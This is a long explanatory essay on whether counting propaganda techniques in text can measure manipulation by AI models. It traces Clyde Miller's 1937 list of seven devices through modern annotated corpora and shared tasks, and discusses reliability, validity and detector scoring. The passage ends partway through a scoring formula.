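# Can Lists of Propaganda Techniques Measure Manipulation by AI Models?

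## What would it mean to measure manipulation by counting techniques?

A propaganda technique is a named way of influencing an audience, such as name-calling, flag-waving or an appeal to fear. Teachers and researchers have drawn up lists of techniques since the 1930s, including a famous American list of seven from 1937. Computer scientists now use such lists to label news articles and to train programs that find techniques automatically. More recently, they have begun to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, by collecting a model's replies, marking the techniques in them and reporting how many they found. The number or rate they report is a technique count, and readers may take it for a measure of how manipulative the model is.

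### Propaganda, persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is the broadest of the three terms, covering any attempt, fair or unfair, to change what someone believes or does. Propaganda is persuasion of a large audience on behalf of some group. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) identifies it by its persuasive function, sizeable audience, underlying group agenda, and use of faulty reasoning or emotional appeals. A chatbot advising one person about their savings doesn't fit that description well, and people who test AI models more often use the term manipulation.

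Manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, contrast it with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. They define an AI model's output as manipulative if it is likely to shape or reinforce a user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and if this is likely to degrade the user's decision-making. Deception, or instilling false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. The definition excludes coercion because manipulation is a form of persuasion, which a person can at least in theory resist.

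Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to sustain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same conversation, shames the client about their body.

A technique taxonomy is a list of techniques with a definition for each. Annotators decide whether a stretch of text fits one of the definitions, so they do not have to judge manipulation directly. These lists vary in length. Da San Martino and colleagues found versions with seven techniques, with at least 24 and, on Wikipedia, with 69, and they settled on 18. They kept only techniques that occur in journalism and that an annotator can recognise from the text alone. They left out card stacking, the one-sided selection of facts, because an annotator would have to compare the article with outside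 sources to spot it.

### A passage, its labels and its count

Here is an invented passage from a campaign leaflet:

> The council votes on Tuesday on its shameful plan to sell the waterworks. If the sale goes through, our children will be drinking poison by winter. A private buyer has offered 40 million crowns. Anyone who loves this nation will stand up and stop it.

An annotator applying the definitions of Da San Martino and colleagues might mark three spans, each the exact stretch of text that shows a technique.

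| Span | Technique | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "shameful" | Loaded language | A word with strong emotional implications |
| "If the sale goes through, our children will be drinking poison by winter" | Appeal to fear | Builds support by stirring up anxiety about the alternative |
| "Anyone who loves this nation will stand up and stop it" | Flag-waving | Plays on national feeling to promote an action |

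The sentence about the buyer gets no label. The passage therefore has three labelled spans in 45 words, or 6.7 per hundred words, and three of its four sentences (75 per cent) contain at least one technique. Both figures are technique counts, but one can change without the other. If a stricter annotator also marked "poison" as loaded language inside the longer span, the rate would rise to 8.9 per hundred words, while the share of sentences would stay at 75 per cent.

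In tests of AI models, the unit counted is often the reply. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) look for eight manipulative cues, which are signs of attempted manipulation such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Their main measure, which they call the model's propensity, is the share of replies with at least one cue, so a reply with one cue counts the same as a reply with six.

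### From the text to the model

Most people would count the leaflet's three spans in order to say that the leaflet is manipulative or, if a chatbot wrote it, that the chatbot is. That takes a chain of inferences, from the text to labelled spans, from the spans to a count, from the count to a claim about the text, and from many such texts to a claim about the model. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have long treated interpreting a score as a chain of this sort. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) quotes one of them, Michael Kane, who warns that strong evidence for part of an argument does not make up for weakness elsewhere.

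Labelling can fail because a definition is vague, an annotator misses a span, or the wrong people are doing it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, work through a very similar task, counting the linguistic patterns in a model's outputs that demean social groups, such as comparisons of a group to an animal. Sociolinguists would be good at identifying the patterns, and members of the groups would draw on their own experience. Crowdworkers would cost least but need the most training. Many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to do the labelling, so the count contains the model's errors instead of a human annotator's.

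Adding up the labels assumes that each deserves the same weight. In the leaflet, "shameful" and the threat of poisoned children each add one to the total, though hardly anyone would call them equally serious. Software can also get the sum wrong. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a subtle bug that leaves one of the patterns out of the total.

It is more doubtful that the count supports a claim about the text. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that a score reflects only the properties somebody checked and is no evidence about the rest. If no buyer ever offered 40 million crowns, the sentence about the offer would be a lie, and arguably the worst thing in the leaflet, but it would still add nothing to the count. The sentence about poison would still add one even if inspectors had found dangerous levels of lead at all the buyer's other waterworks, which would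 make it much closer to a fair warning.

A claim about the model also depends on which replies the researchers collected. A model writing campaign leaflets will presumably use flag-waving more often than the same model answering questions about tax forms. Wallach and colleagues therefore want evaluators to specify which population of outputs they mean to describe, and how they will sample from it, before they measure anything.

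Even then, the tested model may differ from the product people use, which can run with other instructions and tools. Reynolds argues that two sound studies form a sound chain of reasoning only if the conclusion of one is the starting point of the next. For instance, vendors of AI tools for legal research advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented content) based on how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17 per cent of queries.

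### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory classifies these failures as problems of reliability ("can it be repeated?") or validity ("is it right?"). *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows these short definitions from political science.

A technique count is reliable if a second annotator, or the same annotator a month later, gets the same number for the same text. As an example of unreliability, Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical model for rating teachers that gave an experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the measure was probably at fault.

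Validity comes in several kinds, and three of them matter most for technique counts.

A list of techniques has *content validity* if it covers all of manipulation and includes nothing else. A list without card stacking or plain lying has obvious gaps. The categories can also be too broad. If "loaded language" includes every strong adjective, for example, the list will count a good deal of honest writing as manipulation.

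Many writers use *construct validity* as the umbrella term for the whole subject, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) does. In a narrower sense, it concerns whether the count rises when there is more manipulation and falls when there is less. One check is whether the count agrees with other, well-tested measures of manipulation. Another is whether it differs from measures of other things. Wallach and colleagues, for example, would compare a count of demeaning text with measures of text that is merely hostile or negative, to make sure the count is not picking up hostility alone. For technique counts, the obvious comparison is with a measure of emotional style. If a heated but honest speech scores as high as a dishonest one, the count may be measuring style rather than manipulation.

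A count of techniques has *predictive validity* if texts or models with higher counts change more beliefs, votes or purchases. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) states the general test for AI evaluations, which is whether the score predicts performance in real deployment.

A measure can be perfectly reliable and still invalid. If people measured manipulation by counting exclamation marks, any two of them would get the same number for a given text, including zero for the leaflet, but they would not be measuring manipulation.

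Jacobs and Wallach discuss an example from American health care. Some programmes offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and many of the models that select the patients use the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. Anyone who adds up the same bills gets the same total. But patients with poor access to care run up smaller bills for the same illness, so even accurate totals understate their need. When Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, they found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, although Black Americans are on average in worse health.

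### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from AI persuasion. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which undermines a person's reasoning regardless of the result. Outcome harm occurs when someone is led to a damaging belief or action, however they were persuaded.

Manipulative processes and harmful outcomes can each occur without the other. A chatbot might use honest argument to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person might go on to develop an eating disorder, which would be a bad outcome of a fair process. The coach who shames a client into exercising manipulates the client but may well improve their health. If everyone who receives the leaflet throws it away unread, it has harmed nobody but still contains three techniques.

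A technique count can therefore be evidence about the process at most. Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity, the rate of manipulative cues, as a stand-in for process harm. They measure outcome harm by efficacy, which is how far people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model. They call it "persuasive" efficacy because people may have responded to the honest arguments in the conversation as well as to the cues.

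Counting techniques is more practical for developers than measuring whether manipulation works, which requires human participants. Researchers cannot ethically do those participants real harm to find out whether a model would cause it. A model's replies are available as soon as it runs, so developers can count the techniques in them before release.

European regulation adds to the demand. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI commit to analysing the systemic risks of their most advanced models and to sending the EU's AI Office a report before putting such a model on the market. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and loss of control. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation, as quoted by the European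 Partnership for Democracy (2025), refers to the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who take high-stakes decisions. A count of techniques in a sample of replies does not show who receives those replies.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code, bans certain manipulative practices, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes this as a high threshold, though one that a practice can cross even if nobody intended to manipulate. A low count of techniques gives some evidence about the means of influence, but so far a count alone gives none about harm. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that if manipulative cues turned out to be strongly associated with changes in what people believe and do, developers could use the rate of cues before release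 to estimate a model's manipulative impact afterwards.

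## Where did the lists of techniques come from, and what were they for?

Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught at Teachers College, Columbia University's school of education, created the American list of seven techniques. He had a personal reason for taking up the subject. In June 1918, as a reporter in Cleveland, he covered a speech against the First World War by the socialist Eugene Debs, told the district attorney that Debs had broken the Espionage Act, and became a lead witness for the prosecution. The court sentenced Debs to ten years in prison. Schiffrin (2022) recounts in *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s* that Miller then spent some months in France, decided that Debs had been right about the war, and came home wanting to get him released.

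### From six devices to seven

Miller called his techniques "devices" and developed them in lectures for teachers. Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, traces an early draft of the list to a chapter Miller wrote for a yearbook of American school administrators, probably in the autumn of 1936. The draft had six devices. It left out plain folks and called transfer "flag waving", a label that reappears in the 18-technique list of 2019. At about the same time, Miller and his assistant, Violet Edwards, applied a full set of seven to the speeches of the 1936 presidential campaign.

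The list became famous through the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which Miller founded in 1937 with $10,000 from Edward Filene, a department-store owner and supporter of President Roosevelt's New Deal. Filene feared that pressure groups were misleading the public, and he wanted schools to teach people how to think instead of what to think. The Institute published the seven devices that November, in the second issue of its monthly bulletin. Miller needed copy quickly, and Sproule concludes that he adapted his teaching materials.

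The Institute for Propaganda Analysis' unsigned article *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937) begins by arguing that propaganda fools people chiefly because they don't recognise it when they see it. According to the article, the devices work because they appeal to emotion rather than reason.

| Device | What the propagandist does | Example from the 1937 article |
|---|---|---|
| Name calling | Gives a person, group or idea a bad name, so that people condemn it without examining the evidence | "Roosevelt is a red. Defeat his program." |
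| Glittering generalities | Ties a programme to "virtue words" such as freedom or honour, so that people approve it without examining the evidence | "The right to work" and "social justice" as slogans in labour disputes |
| Transfer | Carries the authority and prestige of something people revere over to something else | A cartoonist draws Uncle Sam disapproving of a budget for unemployment relief |
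| Testimonial | Has a respected or hated person speak for or against a product or policy | A tired smoker says that a Camel gives "the grandest 'lift'" |
| Plain folks | Presents himself as an ordinary person, just like his audience | A candidate raids the kitchen cupboard for apple pie in front of newspapermen |
| Card stacking | Lies, leaves out facts, distorts the emphasis or changes the subject | A publicity "build-up" makes a mediocre candidate look like an intellectual titan |
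| Band wagon | Urges people to follow the crowd | "Don't throw your vote away. Vote for our candidate. He's sure to win." |

The seven techniques differ in kind. Name calling and glittering generalities are word choices that a reader can underline in a text. Plain folks is a way of behaving, and the band wagon may involve a stadium, music and a parade of a million men. Card stacking covers almost every kind of deception. Miller conceded that it was the hardest to detect, partly because readers often lack the information needed to expose the lie. More than eighty years later, Da San Martino and colleagues left card stacking off their own list for much the same reason.

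### The devices in the classroom

Newspapers, ministers, patriotic groups and teachers sent the Institute many requests to reprint the list. Edgar Dale, an educator on its board, praised Miller for putting complicated logical fallacies in terms that a fourteen-year-old could understand. Pupils at a high school in the Bronx wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices".

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938) reports in the bound volume of its first year's bulletins that more than 400 high schools, colleges and universities had taken part in an experimental study programme. The Institute estimated that a million schoolchildren were using its methods by the end of the 1930s. Schiffrin adds that it corresponded with about 2,500 teachers. These figures are evidence of how widely the list spread, but they don't measure what anyone learned from it.

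Labelling was only one of the exercises in the 1938 volume. Students pasted advertisements and political speeches into a workbook and noted the devices in the margin. They also gave the same speech twice, first in a monotone and then with as much feeling as they could, and discussed the difference. Two or three members of a group might sit apart during an argument and report afterwards which devices their friends had used. The Institute worried that people who studied only other people's propaganda would begin to feel "smug and mentally superior", so it told them to watch for propaganda in what they said themselves.

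The most ambitious use of the list was a book about Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Detroit whose antisemitic radio talks reached an estimated 30 million listeners. The book sold about 30,000 copies. In it, the sociologist Alfred McClung Lee and the anthropologist Elizabeth Briant Lee placed small pictures after phrases in Coughlin's speeches to show which device he was using. *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis* (Lee and Lee, 1995) reproduces the pictures, which include a thumb turned down for name calling, an old shoe for plain folks and an ace of spades for card stacking. Annotators today use a similar method when they mark the spans of text that use a technique.

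Lee and Lee (1939), in *The Fine Art of Propaganda*, wanted readers to separate the device from the idea and then judge the idea on its merits. They did not treat a picture marking a device in the text as a verdict on the speaker. They supplied questions for each device, so that someone who meets a glittering generality, for example, should ask what the virtue word really means and whether the proposal has any legitimate connection with it. They wrote that one of Coughlin's tricks was to sell the anti-democratic notion of a "Corporate State" under a democratic disguise. A listener who noticed the word "democracy" would still have to know what a corporate state was to see through the disguise.

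They also thought that honest people used the devices. A testimonial might give more emphasis to an accurate idea, which they called a fair use. It was unfair if the source was untrustworthy, if the speaker distorted what a trustworthy source had said, or if the source had never said it. The label "testimonial" covers all these cases, so an annotator would have to investigate the source to tell them apart.

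On card stacking, they wrote that in the old discussions around the cracker barrel of a country store, everyone expected each speaker to stack the cards for his own proposal, because the next speaker would stack them the other way. The danger was in hearing only one side. On this view, the harm a one-sided speech does depends on what else its audience hears, so it can't be determined by labelling the speech alone.

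### A separate judgment about ends

The Institute had to allow for good propaganda because its definition was so wide. It defined propaganda as any expression of opinion or action deliberately designed to influence other people towards a predetermined end. A health department's campaign against smallpox would qualify. One of the discussion questions after the November article was whether anyone could use the seven devices in a "right" way, for "good" and "useful" purposes.

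The Institute proposed judging the ends of propaganda by whether it tended to preserve and extend democracy or to undermine it. It divided democracy into political, economic, social and religious freedoms. Charles Beard, a historian on the Institute's board, strongly influenced this test. Miller had written in a draft of the first bulletin that anyone who expresses an opinion is a propagandist. Bauer (2024), in *Glittering Generalities*, found Beard's reply in the margin: "My God—So is science then!" Beard told Miller that he was not God and could not simply sort propaganda into good and bad, and that conformity to democratic principles was the only test they could use.

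Bauer, who worked through the Institute's archives, thinks this solved very little. Miller and his colleagues wrote their own progressive politics into the definition of democracy, including a freedom to take part in organisations that promote better working standards, while Americans were still fighting over the New Deal and trade unions. They could then treat political opponents as people misled by propaganda. In June 1937, Filene warned Miller that he would limit his contributions if the project became a largely "scientific" movement instead of real propaganda against the pressure groups.

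Bauer's evidence is a serious objection to how the Institute judged ends, but it doesn't show that people could do without judging them. If anything, counting devices would have hidden the dispute, since a speech for the New Deal and a speech against it could easily have contained the same number.

### Objections from friends and enemies

Several members of the board disliked the devices. The sociologist Robert Lynd passed on a student's complaint that the November issue read like a high-school freshman's attempt to summarise a book by Harold Lasswell, a political scientist known for his study of propaganda in the First World War. The complaint was partly fair. Miller, for instance, defined the testimonial almost circularly, as a device in which the propagandist "makes use of testimonials". Two years later, Lee and Lee added that the testimonial comes from a respected or hated person. They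 defended the devices' simple, popular names by saying that anyone could use them, but Sproule judges that the Institute never improved much on its first thin descriptions.

The categories also overlap. Miller classified the cartoon of Uncle Sam as transfer because Uncle Sam is a national symbol. But he also explained that the figure stands for a consensus of public opinion, and that the cartoonist wants readers to feel that the whole United States disapproves of relief, which is very close to the band wagon. One reader might find one device in the cartoon and another might find two. This hardly matters in a classroom, where either answer will start a discussion, but it is a serious problem for anyone trying to count the devices.

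In 1942 the sociologist William Garber criticised the method, arguing that taking a statement apart and examining each piece dispassionately does not necessarily lead to understanding it. Some of the Institute's leaders had reached a similar view earlier. Hadley Cantril, a psychologist and the Institute's president, complained in early 1938 that "we are wearing the seven propaganda devices to a frazzle". He wanted something closer to journalism that detailed the motives behind particular campaigns. Beard likewise thought the useful questions were who was spreading a belief, who was paying for it and who expected to gain. By early 1939 the bulletin had mostly stopped labelling devices and was publishing case studies, although the teaching materials kept the list.

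Another worry was that pupils who learned to find tricks everywhere might become cynical and stop believing anything, including what was true. In response, the Institute added what it called the life history method, in which students analysed the influences that had shaped their own opinions. The 1938 volume already had an exercise of this kind, an "intellectual autobiography". Each member of a group wrote down his political, economic, social and religious beliefs, who he had got them from, how long he had held them and his best reasons for keeping them. Unlike searching for devices, this exercise requires students to question their own views and give reasons for them.

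The columnist Max Lerner made the political version of the charge, writing that the Institute was turning Americans into a "nation of amateur detectives" who looked for hidden propaganda in every attempt to alert them to Nazi strategy. He thought the resulting "universal skepticism" led to collective indecision, which helped Hitler. The Institute had pointed out self-serving language in both British and German propaganda. It could reply that it had always asked readers to judge the ends of propaganda separately, and that anyone who did so would not equate Britain with Nazi Germany. But the devices were by far the best-known part of its work, and readers who learned only the list had no basis for distinguishing the two.

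Sproule believes that politics did more than theory or teaching practice to discredit the devices. American liberals were turning from isolationism towards intervention in Europe, and they no longer wanted a general attack on persuasion. The Institute stopped publishing in January 1942. Its official reason was fear that opponents of the war effort would misuse its analyses, but Miller blamed a lack of money.

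### Did pupils learn to resist?

If Miller was right that propaganda fools people chiefly because they do not recognise it, then people who learn to recognise it should be harder to fool. Teachers and psychologists could test this by checking whether lessons helped pupils recognise propaganda and whether the lessons reduced its effect on their attitudes.

The idea of training people to resist propaganda was older than the Institute. William Biddle, who published a book on propaganda and education in 1932, wanted teachers to teach critical thinking by building up pupils' resistance to organised uncritical thought. *Critical Thinking Education in the American Propaganda Movement* (Higuchi, 2013) describes Biddle's proposals and an experiment by a researcher named Jewett in four Minnesota high schools. Jewett compared specially taught pupils with control groups, testing whether they could tell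 apart articles that contained different amounts of propaganda. The taught pupils did much better, and the difference was highly significant. This is good evidence that schools could teach pupils to detect propaganda, but not that they could teach pupils to resist it.

The evidence on resistance was less encouraging. In his doctoral project at the State University of Iowa, *An experiment in teaching resistance to propaganda* (1939), Wayland Osborn concluded that a person may have a great deal of knowledge and intelligence, as the usual tests measure them, "and yet be highly susceptible to propaganda influences". *The NEA's de-emphasis of propaganda in its promotion of critical thinking* (2016), a short history of the episode, quotes this conclusion and traces its influence on teachers. In 1937 the National Council for the Social Studies had devoted a yearbook, *Education Against Propaganda*,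 to helping pupils resist propaganda, with a focus on techniques. Five years later, two contributors to its yearbook on critical thinking, Howard Anderson and Hilda Taba, cited Osborn and judged the approach too narrow because it had not made students any less susceptible. Taba also objected that the approach was merely negative, since it might help students fend off harmful messages but did little to help them reason constructively about anything else.

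Later work supported the same conclusion. Sproule reports that experimenters soon found that learning the devices did not reliably stop propaganda from changing attitudes. He cites, among others, a 1944 article by Rex Collier on how propaganda affects people who have critically examined it. Learning the devices may still have helped in some classes. Sproule also points out that Miller meant the devices as an aid to criticism, which is a more modest aim than immunity. But Lee and Lee had promised that knowing the devices "keeps us from being fooled". The experiments count against that promise and against the 1937 diagnosis, since a person can evidently recognise propaganda and still be influenced by it.

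Psychologists of the time also tried to measure readers. *The Construction of 'Critical Thinking'* (Lamont, 2020) begins this history with the "fair-mindedness" tests that Goodwin Watson published in 1925. Watson checked religious and economic opinions for inconsistency and extremity rather than marking them right or wrong. It was inconsistent, for example, to disapprove of faith cures among Roman Catholics but not among Protestant evangelicals. By 1938 he and Edward Glaser had turned the tests into the Watson-Glaser Tests of Critical Thinking, long the most widely used of their kind. Glaser also helped the Institute prepare a set of "Survey of Opinion" tests to accompany its study materials. These 1930s efforts to bring measurement into propaganda education scored students rather than the propaganda they studied.

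### Lasswell's counts

Lasswell was meanwhile developing quantitative content analysis, in which a researcher fixes a set of categories in advance, such as favourable and unfavourable mentions of a country, and then counts how often each occurs in a body of material. The categories need to be distinct, or the same sentence will add to several totals and two analysts will report different results. Miller's devices overlapped, which Sproule gives as the reason they were of no use for Lasswell's kind of work.

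In 1942, American prosecutors used Lasswell's method at the trial of William Dudley Pelley, a publisher with Nazi sympathies. Lasswell testified for the government, comparing the themes in Pelley's magazine with those of German propaganda. Such a comparison can show that two bodies of text are similar in content, but not that readers believed them or that the writer used unfair means of persuasion. The claim of similarity was narrower than the one people now draw from technique counts, and better supported by its evidence.

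Other social scientists lost interest in the devices for a different reason. They wanted to know how much a message changed people's attitudes, and for that purpose it didn't matter whether they called it education or propaganda. The psychologist Leonard Doob, who had sat on the Institute's board, later said that after the Second World War he would not have dreamed of using the seven devices in a scholarly work.

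### Later reworkings

Teachers were more faithful to Miller's list. Burkhart (1970), in *An Experiment in Teaching the Techniques of Detecting Propaganda*, describes lessons on seven techniques in one grade at a Cincinnati school. The list, adapted from a 1963 textbook on reading, is the same as Miller's except that it calls name calling "bad name" and glittering generalities "glad name". It also keeps the overlap between testimonial and transfer, since Burkhart defines the testimonial as similar to transfer, except that a person names the object of the propaganda.

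Hugh Rank rebuilt the scheme around how persuaders use emphasis. Sproule counts Rank's "intensify/downplay" framework among the reworkings of the devices. Persuaders can intensify a point by repeating it, by associating it with something the audience already loves or hates, or by composition, meaning the arrangement of words and images. They can downplay a point by omitting it, diverting attention from it or confusing the issue. They typically intensify their own strengths and their rivals' weaknesses, and downplay their own weaknesses and their rivals' strengths. In this framework, transfer, testimonial and name calling are all forms of association, and card stacking splits into several parts.

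Rank's scheme lists omission as a separate technique, which suits a reader who is willing to ask what is missing but is awkward for an annotator who wants to mark spans of text. For example, the leaflet about the waterworks gives the buyer's price but does not mention what the council would do with the money. If the council planned to spend it on replacing the city's lead pipes, that would be a very important omission, but the annotator would have no words to underline.

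## How are techniques marked in text and found by machine?

Miller's readers marked devices to help them think about a speech. The computer scientists who took up the lists in the late 2010s wanted labelled examples to train programs to do the marking. Earlier projects had labelled whole articles, often without anyone reading them. Researchers instead labelled every article "propaganda" if it came from a news outlet that somebody had rated as propagandistic.

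Da San Martino and colleagues objected that articles from the same outlet can differ. Propagandistic sites sometimes publish neutral articles to seem credible, and respected newspapers occasionally push an agenda. Labelling articles by outlet can also train a program to detect the wrong thing. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 model that did well on outlets in its training data and much worse on new ones. A later study concluded that models trained this way may learn to recognise the outlet rather than the propaganda.

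Marking techniques in the text seemed to offer a way around the problem. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019), a report on an early competition, also argues for marking them because anyone can examine the language, while it is hard to prove that a writer meant to manipulate. A program that points to particular phrases can also show readers why it flagged an article.

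### The Propaganda Techniques Corpus

The Propaganda Techniques Corpus, which Da San Martino and colleagues built in 2019, contains 451 news articles from 48 outlets, about 350,000 words. The researchers hired six professionals from an annotation company to label the articles. They had considered paying members of the public to do this online, but in preliminary experiments the average annotator could not set aside their own views and was unlikely to call a text propaganda if they agreed with it. Learning the definitions of 18 techniques also takes longer than most crowdworkers will spend.

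Two annotators read each article independently. Their annotations often differed, mostly because one had missed something the other had marked. They then met a third person, the consolidator, to go through the doubtful cases and agree on a final set of spans. The work took 395 hours, or about 53 minutes per article.

Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) reprint the annotation instructions in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, their report on a later competition. A flowchart leads the annotator through questions to one of the techniques. Annotators should select the smallest stretch of text that shows the technique. They should also stay detached from the content, because their task is only to spot techniques, whereas Lee and Lee wanted readers to judge the message as well.

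| Technique | What the writer does | Spans in the corpus | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Uses words with strong emotional implications, good or bad | 2,547 | 24 |
| Name calling or labelling | Gives the target a label that the audience hates, fears or admires | 1,294 | 26 |
| Repetition | Repeats a message until the audience accepts it | 767 | 17 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Makes something seem larger or smaller than it is | 571 | 45 |
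| Doubt | Questions someone's credibility | 562 | 123 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Stirs up anxiety about an alternative | 367 | 94 |
| Flag-waving | Plays on feeling for a nation or other group | 330 | 62 |
| Causal oversimplification | Names one cause where there are several | 233 | 121 |
| Slogans | Uses a brief, striking phrase | 172 | 25 |
| Appeal to authority | Offers an authority's word as the only evidence | 169 | 131 |
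| Black-and-white fallacy | Presents two options as the only ones | 134 | 98 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | Closes off discussion with a stock phrase, such as "it is what it is" | 95 | 35 |
| Whataboutism | Charges an opponent with hypocrisy without answering the argument | 76 | 121 |
| Reductio ad Hitlerum | Links an idea to a group the audience despises | 66 | 95 |
| Red herring | Brings in something irrelevant | 48 | 64 |
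| Bandwagon | Urges people to do what everyone else is doing | 17 | 100 |
| Obfuscation | Is deliberately vague | 17 | 108 |
| Straw man | Refutes a distorted version of the opponent's view | 15 | 79 |

Loaded language and name calling make up 51 per cent of the spans, while the three rarest techniques together make up less than one per cent. A total over the whole list is therefore largely a count of emotive words and labels, and an article could contain several straw men without having an unusually high total. These articles may contain few straw men, but annotators may also notice a rude adjective more easily than a distorted argument.

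The articles are also unrepresentative of the news. The researchers rejected outlet ratings as labels but still used them to choose which articles to annotate, and 372 of the 451 articles come from 13 outlets rated as propagandistic. Three of those outlets supplied 244 articles, including 133 from Freedom Outpost.

### How the list changed

Later teams reused the corpus and changed the list, usually for a competition called a "shared task". Research groups in a shared task train detectors on the same data, and the organisers score the detectors on articles whose labels they have kept secret.

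| Year and material | Labels | Changes from the 2019 list |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, news articles (SemEval-2020 Task 11) | 14 | Merges whataboutism, straw man and red herring; merges bandwagon and reductio ad Hitlerum; drops obfuscation |
| 2021, memes (SemEval-2021 Task 6) | 22 | Adds smears and glittering generalities, plus transfer and appeal to strong emotions for images only |
| 2023, news in several languages (SemEval-2023 Task 3) | 23, in six groups | Separates appeal to hypocrisy from whataboutism; adds questioning the reputation, appeal to values, appeal to time and consequential oversimplification; renames several others |

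The organisers of the 2020 task merged techniques because the rare ones gave a program too few examples to learn from. The techniques in each merger had something in commonFor example, bandwagon and reductio ad Hitlerum both judge an idea by who likes it. But one merged label covers both distorting an opponent's views and changing the subject, so counts of that label don't show how often writers distort their opponents' views.

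The list for memes again includes two of Miller's devices, glittering generalities and transfer. Two others, card stacking and plain folks, are on none of these later lists. Annotators can miss a lot by reading only a meme's words. Dimitrov and colleagues had annotators label 950 memes, first from the text alone and then with the pictures. The annotators found smears in 263 memes the first time and 602 the second.

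*Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) describes the list of 23 techniques and the corpus used in the 2023 competition. The corpus contains 1,612 articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian, with more than 37,000 marked spans. About 40 annotators, many of them fact-checkers, media analysts or linguists, marked the spans using 60 pages of guidelines. Curators then sorted the marked phrases alphabetically to check whether similar phrases had similar labels.

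Even with that much care, the boundary between two labels can stay unclear. Piskorski and colleagues split the old "whataboutism" label in two, using "appeal to hypocrisy" for accusing an opponent of hypocrisy and keeping "whataboutism" only for distracting from the topic. Yet in their overview of the list, the short definition of whataboutism is still charging an opponent with hypocrisy.

The 23 labels were also used in 2024 in ArPro, a corpus of Arabic newspaper text, and in a shared task at CheckThat!, an annual series of competitions on misinformation. In 2025 one shared task covered parliamentary debates and social media in Slavic languages, and another covered posts from Telegram, the messaging service that many Ukrainians use for news. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) has about 7,500 fragments labelled with 25 techniques. *Hidden Persuasion* (2025), one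 team's entry for the Telegram task, describes posts in Ukrainian and Russian that often use several techniques at once. The task's organisers supplied the text of the posts but no information about who had posted them or how readers had responded.

The following invented sentence, from an election in the town with the waterworks, gets a different count depending on the list:

> The mayor tells us to save water while he fills his own swimming pool, so the time has come to elect someone who believes in fairness.

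With the 2019 list, an annotator would probably mark the first half of the sentence as whataboutism and nothing in the second, for a count of one. With the 2021 list, "fairness" also counts as a glittering generality, which makes two, or three if the annotator treats the remark about the pool as a smear. With the 2023 list, the sentence contains an appeal to hypocrisy, an appeal to time and an appeal to values. The rate for the same sentence rises from 3.8 techniques per hundred words with the 2019 list to 11.5 with the 2023 list. Miller's seven devices also give a count of one, but for "fairness", and the remark about the swimming pool is left unmarked.

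The number of techniques counted in a text depends on the counting rules as well as the list of techniques. The 2019 instructions give "either we go to war or we will perish" as an example of both an appeal to fear and a black-and-white fallacy, so it counts twice. Annotators assigned 1,790 technique labels in the test articles for the 2020 competition, but merging overlapping spans leaves 1,405. Repetition also raises the total, because the 2019 annotators marked both the original phrase and every repeat of it.

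Rates also differ widely between languages in the 2023 corpus. Based on the totals in Piskorski and colleagues' paper, annotators marked about 19 spans per thousand words in English, 26 in Polish and 49 in German. The English articles came from the earlier corpus, with slightly revised labels, and most were from outlets rated as propagandistic. The articles in other languages came from both mainstream and alternative media. If the rate tracked propaganda, we would expect it to be high in English, but it was lowest there. Different annotators, newer guidelines, different topics and the languages themselves could all have contributed, and the totals can't separate these causes.

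### Scoring a detector

Researchers score a detector by comparing its output with the annotators' final labels. Precision is the share of the detector's findings that match those labels. Recall is the share of the annotators' labels that the detector also found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower score than to the higher one when they differ.

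An ordinary average of precision and recall can score a poor program too highly. In the 2019 corpus, a program that flags every sentence in the test articles finds all the sentences with a technique, so its recall is 1. Only 24 per cent of the flagged sentences contain one, so its precision is 0.24. The ordinary average would be 0.62, while F1 is 0.39.

Spans need something more forgiving, because a detector that marks "its shameful plan" where the annotator marked "shameful" is not simply wrong. Da San Martino and colleagues adapted a measure from plagiarism detection that gives partial credit. Take a detector's span *s* and an annotator's span *t*. The credit for the pair is:

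> C(s, t, h) = (number of characters that s and t share) ÷ h, if they have the same label; otherwise 0

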